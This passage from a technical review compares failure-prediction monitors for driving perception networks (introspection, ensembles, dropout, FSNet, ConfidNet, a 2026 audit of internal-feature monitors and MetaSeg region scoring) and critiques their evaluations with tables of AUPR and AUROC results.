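With 6% of the test pixels wrong, a random monitor would score about 0.06, so all five monitors locate errors much better than chance, though none would give a planner an accurate map of them. Kuhn reported no false positive rates, but the two bell curves from the first section allow a rough estimate for an image of a million pixels with 60,000 errors. At a threshold that catches half of the errors, the ensemble would also flag about 53,000 correct pixels, introspection about 45,000 and the two combined about 36,000. To catch 95% of the errors, introspection would have to flag almost half of the correct pixels, and only about one flagged pixel in nine would be an error.

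The ranking also depends on the threshold. The ensemble was more precise at low recall, and introspection was more precise once recall exceeded about 0.4. Kuhn considered high recall more important because a false alarm is less dangerous than a missed error. A designer who wanted only a few reliable alarms would have reason to choose the ensemble.

Introspection needs much less computation than the other methods because it adds only one decoder to a network that is already running, whereas the ensemble needs five full networks and dropout needs ten passes. However, the best result in the table comes from combining introspection with the ensemble, which still requires all five networks. The improvement from combining them suggests that they detect partly different errors, as one would expect if one method depends on disagreement between networks and the other on the appearance of the scene.

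In Kuhn's three example images, dropout mostly marks the borders between classes. The ensemble also marks some larger areas but falsely predicts errors in the middle of a road. Introspection marks connected patches, including a pedestrian's head and a stretch of pavement that DeepLabV3+ had mislabelled. Kuhn argues that patches are easier for a human operator to interpret, since a thin line of predicted errors around a pedestrian doesn't show whether the network missed the person or only drew the outline badly. Three images are too few to establish how often the patches are right.

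Introspection had an advantage over the ensemble because it used the labels of all 32,000 images. Kuhn describes the ensemble's extra networks as copies of the first with different starting weights, which implies that they learned from only the first 16,000. An ensemble trained on the full set might have closed the gap of 0.03. On Cityscapes, however, all the methods used the same training images, and introspection had a larger lead.

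### Pedestrians and other classes

Kuhn left out the seven rarest of A2D2's 38 classes, which together made up less than 0.1% of the test pixels and included animals and dirt from rain. Introspection alone scored higher than both reference methods in 16 of the remaining 31 classes. Introspection or one of its combinations scored best in 22 classes. The table gives AUPR-Error for some of the classes that matter most for driving.

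| Class | Dropout | Ensemble | Introspection | Introspection and ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.350 | 0.360 | 0.452 | 0.497 |
| Pedestrian | 0.576 | 0.637 | 0.553 | 0.608 |
| Bicycle | 0.513 | 0.515 | 0.516 | 0.545 |
| Small vehicle, such as a motorcycle | 0.446 | 0.423 | 0.581 | 0.565 |
| Truck | 0.724 | 0.784 | 0.762 | 0.770 |
| Obstacles and trash | 0.806 | 0.821 | 0.765 | 0.776 |
| Normal road surface | 0.338 | 0.259 | 0.263 | 0.294 |

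AUPR-Error depends on the share of wrong pixels, so these figures are comparable within a row but not between rows. Introspection may score higher for pedestrians (0.553) than for cars (0.452) only because DeepLabV3+ mislabelled a larger share of the pedestrian pixels.

For pedestrians, introspection had the lowest score of all the methods, and adding it to the ensemble made the ensemble worse. An engineer who chose a monitor by its average over all pixels would have chosen one that was worse at finding errors on people and on obstacles lying on the road. Kuhn attributes this to introspection's need for recorded examples, which are scarce for rare classes, whereas the variance of an ensemble needs none. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because introspection also did worse than dropout on the normal road surface, where examples were plentiful.

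Kuhn says the method's main limit is that an introspective monitor can predict only failures that resemble the ones it trained on. Kuhn recommends combining introspection with a method based on the network's output, and using a separate detector for unfamiliar objects. The monitor also has to be updated whenever engineers retrain the segmentation network. The retrained network will make different mistakes, so they have to collect new error maps and retrain the second decoder.

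### The missing comparison with softmax confidence

Kuhn did not test the monitor that needs the least computation, one minus the softmax confidence. Kuhn distrusted it because softmax values are overconfident, but an overconfident score can still rank pixels well. Corbière and colleagues used it as their baseline in 2019, and their own monitor was only slightly better on road scenes.

Dropout cannot substitute for the missing softmax baseline either. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) describes a software library for such comparisons and includes a test on MUAD, a set of computer-generated driving scenes. Among the 80% of pixels with the lowest risk scores, a plain segmentation network had an error rate of 1.20%, while the version with ten dropout passes had 1.72%. Some of that difference may come from poorer segmentation rather than poorer ranking, but it shows that a method that beats dropout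 may not beat the plain network. In Kuhn's experiment, softmax confidence could have scored below 0.373 or above 0.440.

More recent results for object detectors make the gap matter more. Keser and Knoll compared a monitor trained only on a detector's confidence scores with two monitors that use internal features from the last layer of the detector's backbone, and with their own, which combines four layers. The figures are AUROC values for predicting whether the detector, in this case DETR, missed any object in an image.

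| Monitor | KITTI | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores only | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Last layer | 0.891 | 0.774 |
| Last layer, weak activations removed | 0.887 | 0.770 |
| Four layers combined | 0.912 | 0.805 |

The internal features clearly helped on KITTI, a set of 7,481 images. On the larger and more varied BDD100K, the confidence scores beat both single-layer monitors, and the best monitor's lead shrank to less than one point. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, likewise found that monitors without access to internal features did better in two other driving tasks. Kuhn's results are therefore good evidence that introspection can outperform dropout or ensemble variance, but they don't show whether a second decoder was worth training.

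Keser and Knoll also looked at some of their monitor's false alarms. In one, the detector had found distant vehicles that the annotators had left out, and in another it had found an unlabelled bicycle. A missing label would count as a mistake in Kuhn's error maps, and the second decoder would learn to predict it.

### From single images to video

A shadow that crosses the road can look like an object in one image and not in the next. Kuhn therefore gave both the segmentation network and the monitor the current image and the three before it. The encoder processes each image separately. Convolutional LSTMs, layers that carry forward a memory of earlier feature maps, then combine the four sets of features before they reach the decoders. The segmentation itself hardly changed, with mean average precision rising from 91.1% to 91.2% on simulated scenes and from 84.6% to 85.6% on Cityscapes.

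The simulated scenes came from DAVID (Densely Annotated Video Driving), a dataset that Kuhn generated with the open driving simulator CARLA. It has 28 sequences totalling 10,767 images, recorded at 10 images per second in sun, rain and cloud, and the simulator supplies the correct class of every pixel. Kuhn used 11 sequences to train the segmentation network, 11 to collect its errors, three for validation and three for testing. *Value of Temporal Dynamics Information in Driving Scene Segmentation* (2019) had already described a dataset of similar size, with over 10,000 finely labelled images from a single real drive, although the dissertation calls DAVID about nine times as large as the largest comparable public dataset.

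| Monitor, AUPR-Error | DAVID | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 44.2% | 53.8% |
| Introspection, single image | 55.3% | 67.3% |
| Introspection, video, own encoder | 57.0% | 71.5% |
| Introspection, video, shared encoder | 60.6% | 76.1% |

All three introspective monitors did much better than the ensemble. The two video monitors also did better than the single-image one, but it is less clear how much of that gain came from the video. The single-image monitor could not share the video network's encoder, so Kuhn trained it from scratch. The fair comparison is therefore with the video monitor that also had its own encoder. In that comparison, the extra images added 1.7 points on DAVID and 4.2 on Cityscapes. Sharing the encoder added another 3.6 and 4.6 points, at least as much as the video did.

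Kuhn took the higher scores on Cityscapes as a sign that introspection works better on complex real scenes, where the segmentation network makes more mistakes for the monitor to learn from. That may be true, but we can't conclude it from these scores, because AUPR-Error tends to rise with the share of wrong pixels, even if the monitor is no better. The ensemble also scored almost ten points higher on Cityscapes than on DAVID.

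The results for individual classes are less favourable to video than the averages are. On Cityscapes, the video monitor was better in only eight of the 19 classes.

| Class, AUPR-Error on Cityscapes | Single image | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 73.5% | 88.5% |
| Sidewalk | 81.6% | 88.4% |
| Car | 47.5% | 57.5% |
| Person | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| Rider | 89.0% | 83.1% |
| Bicycle | 93.1% | 85.3% |
| Motorcycle | 85.9% | 68.7% |
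| Traffic light | 38.1% | 29.5% |

The average falls slightly, from 70.4% to 69.2%, when every class counts equally. The large gains are on road, pavement and buildings, which cover most of an image, while the monitor did worse on two-wheelers and their riders. The size of the overall gain is unclear because the dissertation gives two averages for the single-image monitor on Cityscapes, 67.3% in the main comparison and 71.5% beside the class results. The improvement is 8.8 points by the first figure and 4.6 by the second.

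The pattern is similar on DAVID. Video helped in nine of 12 classes, but the score for pedestrians fell from 88.9% to 87.2% and the score for cars from 61.0% to 56.2%. Kuhn attributes the gains on road and pavement to passing shadows and temporary obstructions, which are easier to recognise over several images in a row. The dissertation doesn't explain why moving objects in the simulator didn't benefit most from video, although one would have expected them to.

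### Forecasting error maps

Predicting where errors will appear could give the vehicle time to prepare. In *Predicting Deeper into the Future of Semantic Segmentation*, Luc, Neverova and colleagues (2017) trained a network to forecast the class labels of future camera images. They found that forecasting the labels directly worked substantially better than forecasting the image and then segmenting it. Kuhn applied the idea to errors, training a separate network to forecast the true error map at each distance from one to five images ahead. Each network receives the last four predicted error maps and no camera images.

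Every image needs a target, so Cityscapes, which has one labelled image per clip, was unsuitable. Kuhn used DAVID and a small set of real recordings from *Highway Driving Dataset for Semantic Video Segmentation* (Kim, Yim and Kim, 2020), in which every image is labelled. The baseline reused the current predicted error map unchanged for the later images.

| AUPR-Error | Current image | 1 ahead | 3 ahead | 5 ahead |
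|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVID, copied map | 60.6% | 57.5% | 54.2% | 53.0% |
| DAVID, forecast | 75.8% | 72.9% | 69.6% | 64.4% |
| Highway Driving, copied map | 77.7% | 69.4% | 64.3% | 62.3% |
| Highway Driving, forecast | 74.3% | 73.9% | 72.4% | 71.5% |

Five images ahead, the forecast beat the copy by 11.4 points on DAVID and 9.2 on Highway Driving. Copying is an easy baseline to beat, because everything in the picture shifts as the car moves. *Advancing Semantic Future Prediction through Multimodal Visual Sequence Transformers* (2025), a newer work on forecasting segmentations, treats the copied map as a lower bound. Luc and colleagues had used a harder baseline, in which software estimates the motion of each pixel and shifts the labels accordingly. The same could be done with error maps with little extra work. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the forecasting network had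 learned beyond the motion of the scene.

Kuhn puts the longest forecast at half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres. Half a second is correct for DAVID, but Highway Driving has 30 images per second, so five images span only 0.17 seconds. Even half a second is too short for a person to take over the wheel, but Kuhn suggests it could be enough to point or zoom a sensor at the doubtful area.

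The column for the current image reports a separate experiment, in which the network is meant to improve the monitor's latest error map, using the three before it, rather than forecast a future one. On DAVID, this refinement raised AUPR-Error from 60.6% to 75.8%, a larger gain than from using video or sharing the encoder. On Highway Driving, it lowered the score from 77.7% to 74.3%.

Kuhn suggests the labels as a possible explanation. Kim and colleagues assigned ambiguous edges to an "unknown" class and left it out of the scoring. Many segmentation errors occur at edges, so a network that mainly improved the edges would not score higher. That could explain why the refinement brought no gain, but it doesn't easily explain a loss. Another possibility is the reuse of training images. On Highway Driving, the segmentation network and its monitor were trained on the same 15 clips. If the refinement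 network was trained on those clips too, its training error maps were probably better than any the monitor would produce on new roads. On DAVID, Kuhn had at least trained the segmentation network and the monitor on separate images.

The real-world test was also very small. Kuhn tested on three two-second clips from the Highway Driving dataset, a total of 180 images. The dataset has classes for cars, trucks, lanes and fences but none for people or bicycles, so the forecasts for pedestrians and cyclists remain untested outside the simulator.

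## What the monitor should be allowed to see: FSNet and a 2026 audit

Kuhn's second decoder received the encoder's features, but not the labels whose errors it had to predict. Other researchers have given their monitors different inputs. The choice matters when a carmaker buys its perception network from a supplier. The carmaker has to negotiate for access to internal features if they greatly improve error prediction, but can treat the network as a closed box if the outputs are enough.

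### FSNet: image, outputs and internal features together

Rahman, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021), in *FSNet*, built a monitor that uses everything available. It has two encoders of its own and one decoder:

- One encoder receives the camera image and a single-channel summary of the segmentation network's raw class scores. Training determines how the summary weights the classes.
- The other encoder receives three maps computed from the same scores: the softmax confidence, the entropy and the predicted label of each pixel.
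- The decoder combines the features from both encoders with the features from the last layer of the segmentation network's encoder. It outputs a predicted error map.

The segmentation network first trains alone for 20,000 steps. Both networks then train together for another 10,000 steps on the sum of the segmentation loss and the monitor's loss. Joint training did not work without the first stage, presumably because the true error map changes too fast early in the segmentation network's training.

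The monitor's loss is the same as Kuhn's, with a weight β in place of 10 for wrong pixels (y = 1) and q again for the monitor's output:

L = −[β × y × ln(q) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − q)]

The equation printed in the paper closes the bracket too early, so the minus sign applies only to the term for wrong pixels. The loss on a correct pixel would then be ln(1 − q), which falls without limit as q approaches 1, and training would reward false alarms. This is probably a misprint, since the monitor performs well. The paper does not give the value of β, which an engineer would need to convert q into a probability of error.

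Kuhn froze the encoder before training the monitor, whereas in FSNet the monitor's loss also updates the segmentation network. The risk is that training can reduce this loss by making errors easier to predict instead of rarer. Segmentation did not seem to suffer, with an mIoU of 29.9% compared with 29.8% for a network trained on its own.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar streets

Rahman and colleagues trained all the monitors on Cityscapes. They tested the monitors on 500 other Cityscapes images and on 1,000 images each from BDD100K and Mapillary, two collections that the networks had not been trained on. The table gives percentages for an older segmentation network called FCN8, averaged over the 19 classes.

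| Monitor | Cityscapes AUPR-Error | Cityscapes FPR95 | BDD100K AUPR-Error | BDD100K FPR95 | Mapillary AUPR-Error | Mapillary FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSNet | 67.83 | 21.52 | 72.29 | 51.81 | 68.29 | 40.19 |
| SynthCP | 55.53 | 22.47 | 62.83 | 64.21 | 58.64 | 46.91 |
| Separately trained monitor | 52.16 | 22.34 | 61.77 | 62.51 | 55.50 | 53.44 |
| Softmax confidence | 50.31 | 25.34 | 60.40 | 65.14 | 58.29 | 45.35 |
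| Monte Carlo dropout | 49.23 | 25.16 | 59.77 | 64.68 | 57.34 | 46.81 |
| True-class probability | 48.54 | 32.20 | 57.99 | 75.66 | 56.21 | 47.19 |

SynthCP, from *Synthesize then Compare* (2020), rebuilds the image from the predicted labels and compares it with the camera image. On Cityscapes, FSNet's AUPR-Error is 12.3 points higher than SynthCP's and 17.5 points higher than plain softmax confidence's. Its FPR95 is less than one point better than that of SynthCP or the separately trained monitor, so a designer who had to catch nearly all errors on familiar streets would gain little from FSNet. On BDD100K, FSNet's lead in FPR95 is more than ten points, but its own rate is 51.81%, more than double its rate on Cityscapes. The paper doesn't state whether wrong or correct pixels count as positives for FPR95, so the figure could be the rate of false alarms or of missed errors.

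FSNet's ranking is worse on BDD100K than on Cityscapes, with AUROC falling from 94.4% to 83.2%. Rahman and colleagues describe its higher AUPR-Error on BDD100K as better performance on unfamiliar data, but AUPR-Error rose because FCN8 made more mistakes there.

The separately trained monitor is the 2020 method from Munich, which Rahman and colleagues describe as having no access to the segmentation network's features. But Kuhn and colleagues reported in the same paper that their monitor improved when it shared the segmentation network's encoder. Rahman and colleagues therefore compared FSNet with the weaker version of the Munich method.

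### Which inputs FSNet needed

Rahman and colleagues also retrained the monitor with one input removed at a time, for both FCN8 and DeepLabV2, another segmentation network from the same period.

| Input removed | AUPR-Error, FCN8 | AUPR-Error, DeepLabV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.83 | 57.84 |
| Entropy | 67.20 | 53.19 |
| Softmax confidence | 61.88 | 50.51 |
| Camera image | 60.01 | 52.17 |
| Internal features | 52.77 | 54.78 |
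| Summary of raw scores | 51.40 | 45.53 |
| Predicted labels | 45.85 | 36.19 |

For both networks, the most valuable input to the monitor was the map of predicted labels, which the network itself outputs. This makes sense because a monitor that receives an image of a pedestrian's coat needs the predicted label "car" to detect that it is wrong. Without the label, the monitor can only estimate how often the network fails on coats.

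Removing the internal features lowered FSNet's score by 15 points for FCN8 but only 3 for DeepLabV2. The paper gives one score for each version and no measure of how much scores vary between training runs, so the smaller difference may be partly chance. Training on a random fifth of the images also lowered FSNet's score, to 65.48 for FCN8 and 50.64 for DeepLabV2, barely above SynthCP's 49.99.

### Would the gains carry over to better networks?

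FCN8 reached an mIoU of 29.9% on Cityscapes and DeepLabV2 33.2%, compared with 76.6% for the SAM2-based network from Karlsruhe and 84.5% for a large network built on DINOv2. Because a rare class counts as much as road in mIoU, a score of 30% means that the network did very badly on many of the classes, not that it got 70% of the pixels wrong.

A weak segmentation network makes the monitor's task easier. FSNet's encoders were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they might recognise a bicycle that FCN8 had labelled as road. A modern network would probably label the bicycle correctly. Its remaining errors would more often be at blurred edges or on objects that neither network has learned to recognise, so examining the image again would help the monitor less.

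Published results are mixed on whether a monitor learns less when the network it monitors makes fewer errors. On Cityscapes, FSNet led SynthCP by 7.9 points for DeepLabV2, the better network, and by 12.3 for FCN8. On BDD100K, the lead was larger for DeepLabV2, at 18.2 points compared with 9.5 for FCN8. Corbière and colleagues found their largest gains over softmax confidence on a very accurate classifier of handwritten digits, where AUPR-Error rose from 37.7% to 57.4%. This suggests that a shortage of errors does not always prevent a monitor from learning, although digits are much simpler than street scenes.

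FSNet also learns from errors on the segmentation network's own training images, and a more powerful network might make too few of them to learn from. In experiments by Corbière and colleagues, a CIFAR-100 classifier labelled 95.6% of its training images correctly but only 66.0% of held-out ones. FSNet's 12-point lead is therefore weak evidence about the networks a carmaker would use today.

### Predicting the probability of the true class

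The monitor in the last row of the FSNet comparison uses Corbière and colleagues' 2019 method. Suppose a network gives a pixel a probability of 0.65 for car and 0.35 for person. The softmax confidence and the entropy are the same whether the pixel shows a car or a person. The probability of the true class is 0.65 if the pixel shows a car, which makes the prediction right, and 0.35 if it shows a person, which makes the prediction wrong.

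ConfidNet, the small network that estimates this probability on the road, takes the features just before the classifier's final layer and passes them through five layers of its own. For segmentation, these layers process each pixel's features separately. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimate c and the probability that the classifier gave to the true class:

L = [c − P(true class)]²

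In a variant, the target is the true class's probability divided by the largest probability, which gives 1 for every correctly labelled pixel and 0.24 / 0.67 = 0.36 for the pixel on the pedestrian's leg. The targets for right and wrong pixels no longer overlap, but the network has to output the same value for all correct pixels, which is harder to learn from a few errors.

| Monitor on CamVid | AUPR-Error |
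|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.5% |
| Network trained on right or wrong | 49.0% |
| Network trained on true-class probability | 50.5% |
| Network trained on the ratio | 51.4% |

The differences are small, and the order did not hold in the FSNet comparison. The monitor trained on true-class probability scored below softmax confidence on all three datasets there, and below the separately trained right-or-wrong monitor on Cityscapes and BDD100K. Rahman and colleagues note that such monitors learned from a separate set of images only 20% to 25% as large as the segmentation dataset, which could explain some of the gap. Corbière and colleagues found that training ConfidNet on held-out images lowered AUPR-Error on handwritten digits from 57.3% to 33.4%, because the small held-out set contained few mistakes, but on CamVid it fell by only 0.1 points.

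Another possibility is that ConfidNet starts from the watched network's own features, while the separately trained monitor learns new ones from the image. If FCN8's features are poor, a monitor that relies on them starts at a disadvantage, and access to the network's internals cannot replace access to the image and the outputs.

### The 2026 audit

FSNet's designers tested internal features by removing them from one monitor. In September 2026, Advani and colleagues built a study around this kind of test. They argue that a monitor can predict failures well from internal features even if those features add nothing to what the outputs already reveal. To find out whether the features add anything, one has to train a strong monitor on the outputs alone, then add the features and measure the difference on the same data.

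The 2026 audit covered two driving networks, LaneSegNet and VAD. LaneSegNet maps the surrounding lanes from seven cameras. A frame counted as a failure if the average Chamfer distance between the predicted and true lanes was more than 0.5 metres. This distance averages the gap between each point on one line and the nearest point on the other, in both directions. VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds. A plan counted as a failure if it was on average more than two metres from the human driver's path.

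For LaneSegNet, the output monitor received 167 measurements of the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, length, curvature and width, and the distances between near-duplicates. For VAD, the monitor without internal access received only 24 numbers, describing the planned path, the driving command and the car's own state. The monitors with internal access received compressed summaries of the internal features. All the monitors were small neural networks trained on recorded failures, and the driving networks stayed frozen.

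| Failure to predict, AUROC | Internal features | Outputs, plus vehicle state for VAD | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane map off by more than 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Planned path off by more than 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Planned path within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not reported |

Adding the features to the lane monitor changed its AUROC by −0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.035 to +0.008, so the audit could not distinguish the effect from zero. Advani and colleagues also trained the two lane monitors separately and combined their scores. When the combined monitor rejected the riskiest 20% of frames, 32.78% of the remaining frames were failures, compared with 32.86% for the output monitor alone.

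Advani and colleagues also used a broader definition of failure for VAD that included collisions. Internal features gave an AUROC of 0.844, higher than the planned path and the command (0.815) or the car's state and the command (0.753), but lower than the path, state and command combined (0.900). A comparison with only one of the two weaker baselines would have led to the opposite conclusion, that internal features predict failure better.

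The comparison for planned paths could be seen as partly circular, because the monitor receives the same path whose error defines the failure. The last two rows of the table address this objection, because whether a path touches the road boundary or passes close to a road user depends on surroundings that the output monitor does not receive. In those rows, internal features still brought no clear advantage. Neither monitor predicted close passes well, and these are arguably the most dangerous of the failures.

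A monitor can also score highly by recognising a type of situation instead of an error. The driving command alone gave an AUROC of 0.795 for detecting plans whose heading was wrong by more than 10 degrees, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On strongly curved paths, all the monitors performed close to chance. A pixel-level monitor could similarly score well by marking object edges, where errors are common, even if it couldn't tell which edges were wrong.

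### Does the audit contradict the Munich study?

Kuhn found a gain from sharing the encoder, which is compatible with the audit because the two studies made different comparisons. The Munich monitor with its own encoder received the camera image but not the segmentation network's outputs. In the audit, the monitor already had those outputs before it received any internal features. Internal features can be more useful than the raw image and still add nothing once a monitor has the outputs.

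FSNet's removal test is the closest segmentation equivalent of the audit. Adding the internal features to all the other inputs raised AUROC from 91.3% to 94.4% for FCN8, but only from 93.7% to 94.0% for DeepLabV2. On BDD100K, the features made practically no difference to DeepLabV2's AUROC. The audit agrees with the results for DeepLabV2 but not with those for FCN8.

Two differences in design might explain the gain for FCN8. FSNet's monitor receives a map of features, so it can use fine detail at each place in the image. The audit reduced the features to a few hundred numbers per frame, which is enough to describe a scene but may miss details such as a child at the kerb. FSNet also trained the segmentation network and the monitor together, so the features could adapt to predicting errors. A carmaker that buys a finished network from a supplier could not train the two together, even with permission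 to read the features.

The audit does not rule out extra information in the internal features. LaneSegNet computes its lanes from its features, so in principle the full features contain all the information in the lanes, and a perfect monitor could not get worse by receiving both. The slightly lower scores probably mean small monitors learned poorly from many additional inputs. Advani and colleagues studied only two networks, and they say more elaborate monitors might do better.

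Medical research provides an apparent counterexample. In *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) broke down the internal activity of a cancer segmentation network into 1,536 recurring patterns at each of six layers, then trained a classifier to predict failures from these patterns. On prostate scans from a new dataset, the classifier had an AUROC of 73.6%, compared with 53.1% for entropy and 50.0% for softmax confidence, which are both computed from the network's outputs. But only the classifier had learned from recorded failures. Ma and colleagues did not test a classifier trained on the outputs, which might have closed some of the gap.

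### When a missed person leaves nothing to score

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so a monitor always has an output to examine, but an object detector that misses a pedestrian produces no box for that person. The audit did not cover missed lanes, because it counted failures only among lanes that LaneSegNet had drawn and matched to a real lane. Internal features may be more useful for missed objects, since they can contain traces of a person that are too faint to produce a box.

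Confidence can even be misleading. Yatbaz and colleagues used a lidar detector's highest confidence score in each frame to predict whether it had missed a road user, treating low confidence as high risk. The AUROC was 0.436, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. They suggest that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, so at least one detection is likely to have a high score.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compared a detector's internal features with those of a foundation model. The detector is YOLOv8, and the foundation model is DINO, which learned general visual features from images without human labels. The monitor works as follows:

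1. YOLOv8 and DINO process the same image. Both stay frozen.
2. The monitor merges YOLOv8's features for small, medium and large objects, then uses attention layers to relate them to DINO's summary of the whole image.
3. Two encoders convert the merged features and DINO's summary into lists of 64 numbers, a and b.
4. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them: s = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|). A low score triggers an alarm.

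During training, an image counts as safe only if YOLOv8 found every person in it. The encoders learn to produce similar lists of 64 numbers for safe images and different lists for unsafe ones. Two random lists of this length, treated as vectors, are almost always nearly perpendicular, so Zimmermann and colleagues expect unfamiliar images to trigger an alarm by default.

The test used everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, not driving images. The monitor's threshold was set to reject 5% of the safe images. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the test images and 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. The percentage is higher in the accepted images because the monitor rejects images in which YOLOv8 missed someone, not because it finds the missed people. YOLOv8 still missed 15.5% of the people in the accepted images.

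The monitor's AUROC was 92.9%, while the best of three methods for detecting unfamiliar images reached 54.3%. The comparison is uneven because those methods had learned only from safe images. A monitor that had learned from both kinds of image, but used only DINO's features, raised the share of people found to 69.1%, so adding YOLOv8's features helped a great deal. The angle contributed little, since the share was 83.7% with an ordinary classifier in its place.

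As in the Munich study, the gain is over a monitor that receives only the image. Zimmermann and colleagues did not train a monitor on YOLOv8's boxes and confidence scores. Such a monitor might do well, because an image with twenty people is more likely to contain a missed person than an image with one. The number of boxes alone could predict many of the unsafe images.

The benefit was much smaller on unfamiliar images, such as sketches, paintings and tattoos. YOLOv8 found 29.1% of the people on average without the monitor and 34.2% in the images the monitor accepted. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar images as well, which its results contradict. In rain, snow and fog, the conditions most relevant to driving, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor also requires DINO to process every image, and the paper does not report how long that takes.

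LFA (Layer Feature Attention), the four-layer monitor of Keser and Knoll, averages each layer's features over the whole image and learns a weight for each layer. With the Faster R-CNN detector, LFA reached an AUROC of 0.842 on KITTI, compared with 0.735 for a monitor trained on confidence scores. The gain on BDD100K was much smaller, from 0.701 to 0.716. A higher AUROC did not always mean fewer missed failures at the chosen threshold. With the DETR detector on KITTI, LFA failed to flag 21% of the images in which the detector had missed an object, compared with 6% for a monitor that used only the last layer.

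The choice of layer mattered in the lidar study too. TRIM, the monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, did best with features from two early stages of the detector, reaching an AUROC of 0.704. Features from a later stage alone gave 0.637, and adding them to the early ones lowered the score to 0.692. An engineer with only the later features might conclude that internal access was hardly worthwhile. Neither LFA nor TRIM was tested as an addition to a strong output monitor, so it is still unknown how much internal access adds when the failure is a missed pedestrian.

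## From doubtful pixels to doubtful regions: MetaSeg and its re-examination

The segmentation monitors described so far score single pixels, but a planner makes decisions about objects. Its decisions depend on whether the patch labelled "person" ahead is a real person, and whether the network has missed someone. In 2018, researchers at the University of Wuppertal and Volkswagen built MetaSeg, a monitor that scores regions, which are connected patches of pixels with the same predicted class. A study from October 2026 tested a version of MetaSeg on other networks and in bad weather. In one case, MetaSeg had a better AUROC than another monitor but still left more false regions in use.

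### Why single pixels are a poor unit

Many wrong pixels form thin lines along the borders of objects. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2020) measured the errors of three networks on Cityscapes and found that many were within about five pixels of a border. Software can often repair such errors without raising an alarm. Their method, *SegFix*, does this by giving a border pixel the label of a pixel further inside the object. But if the network has labelled a whole pedestrian as car, the label inside is wrong too, and copying it does not correct the error.

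When a monitor's target counts wrong pixels, border errors can make up most of the count. In the million-pixel image from the first section, a monitor that catches 95% of the 60,000 wrong pixels misses 3,000. A pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 80 pixels tall covers at most 2,400, so the monitor could miss the whole person and still meet its target.

Pixel accuracy can improve while results on people get worse. *Semantic Prism* (2026) describes a refinement step that raised accuracy on Cityscapes by 18.85 percentage points in a narrow band around the borders and by 1.67 points elsewhere, but the number of correct pixels fell for people, riders, motorcycles and trucks.

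One remedy still predicts errors pixel by pixel but treats borders separately. In *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026) trained an error predictor for photographs of skin lesions and for breast ultrasound. They set its threshold with conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses labelled images to find the smallest warning area that keeps the expected share of missed errors below a target. With one threshold for all pixels, the predictor met its target but missed 31.8% of the errors away from the predicted border in the skin images and 36.4% in the ultrasound images. Separate thresholds for pixels near the border and away from it reduced these shares to 19.3% and 20.9%, while the warning area grew by 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points. On skin images from another collection, the thresholds missed their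 targets until the team recalibrated them on 100 of the new images. A threshold calibrated in one city could likewise fail in another.

### How MetaSeg scores a region

Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, made the region itself the unit. MetaSeg needs only the segmentation network's probabilities and works as follows:

1. Cut the predicted label map into regions.
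2. Divide each region into border and interior. A pixel belongs to the interior if all eight of its neighbours are in the same region.
3. Compute two measures of doubt for each pixel. One is the entropy, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. The other is based on the probability margin, the gap between the two most likely classes, and equals one minus that gap. For the pixel on the pedestrian's leg, with 0.67 for car and 0.24 for person, it is 0.57.
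4. Average both measures over the whole region, its border and its interior. Add the region's size, the ratio of its size to its border, and the average probability of each class.
5. Feed these numbers into a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into the probability that the region is false.

A region counts as false if it overlaps no true region of its class. Rottmann and colleagues expressed this through intersection over union (IoU), computed for a single region instead of a whole class. Let k be the predicted region and K all the true regions of the same class that overlap it, with vertical bars for the number of pixels:

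IoU(k) = |k ∩ K| / |k ∪ K|

If the network predicts a person region of 300 pixels, the real person covers 400, and the two share 250 pixels, the IoU is 250 / 450, or 0.56. A perfect match gives 1 and a false region gives 0.

MetaSeg can also estimate the IoU itself, but the standard formula sometimes gives an accurate region a low score. Suppose a tree covers 1,000 pixels and the network predicts a traffic light across it, mislabelling 20 pixels and splitting the rest into pieces of 780 and 200. The smaller piece is entirely correct, yet its IoU is 200 / 1,000, or 0.20. Rottmann and colleagues therefore used an adjusted IoU, which excludes from the union any pixels that other predicted regions of the same class cover. The smaller piece then scores 200 / 220, or 0.91.

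Dividing regions into border and interior matters because even correct regions have doubtful borders. For example, the network might label two regions as person, one a compact patch of 20 by 20 pixels and the other a strip of 4 by 100.

| | Patch | Strip |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 400 | 400 |
| Border pixels | 76 | 204 |
| Interior pixels | 324 | 196 |
| Mean entropy, whole region | 0.30 | 0.30 |
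| Mean entropy, border | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean entropy, interior | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Size divided by border | 5.3 | 2.0 |

A monitor that used only the mean entropy would give both regions the same score. In the strip, most of the entropy comes from the border, and the interior entropy is low. In the patch, the entropy extends through the interior, which makes the patch more suspect. Shape suggests the opposite, because thin regions tend to match the ground truth less well. For the stronger of the two networks in the 2018 study, the correlation with the adjusted IoU was −0.72 for interior entropy, −0.44 for border entropy and +0.51 for the ratio of size to border. The logistic regression uses regions whose true labels are known to learn how to weigh such conflicting indicators.

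### The original results

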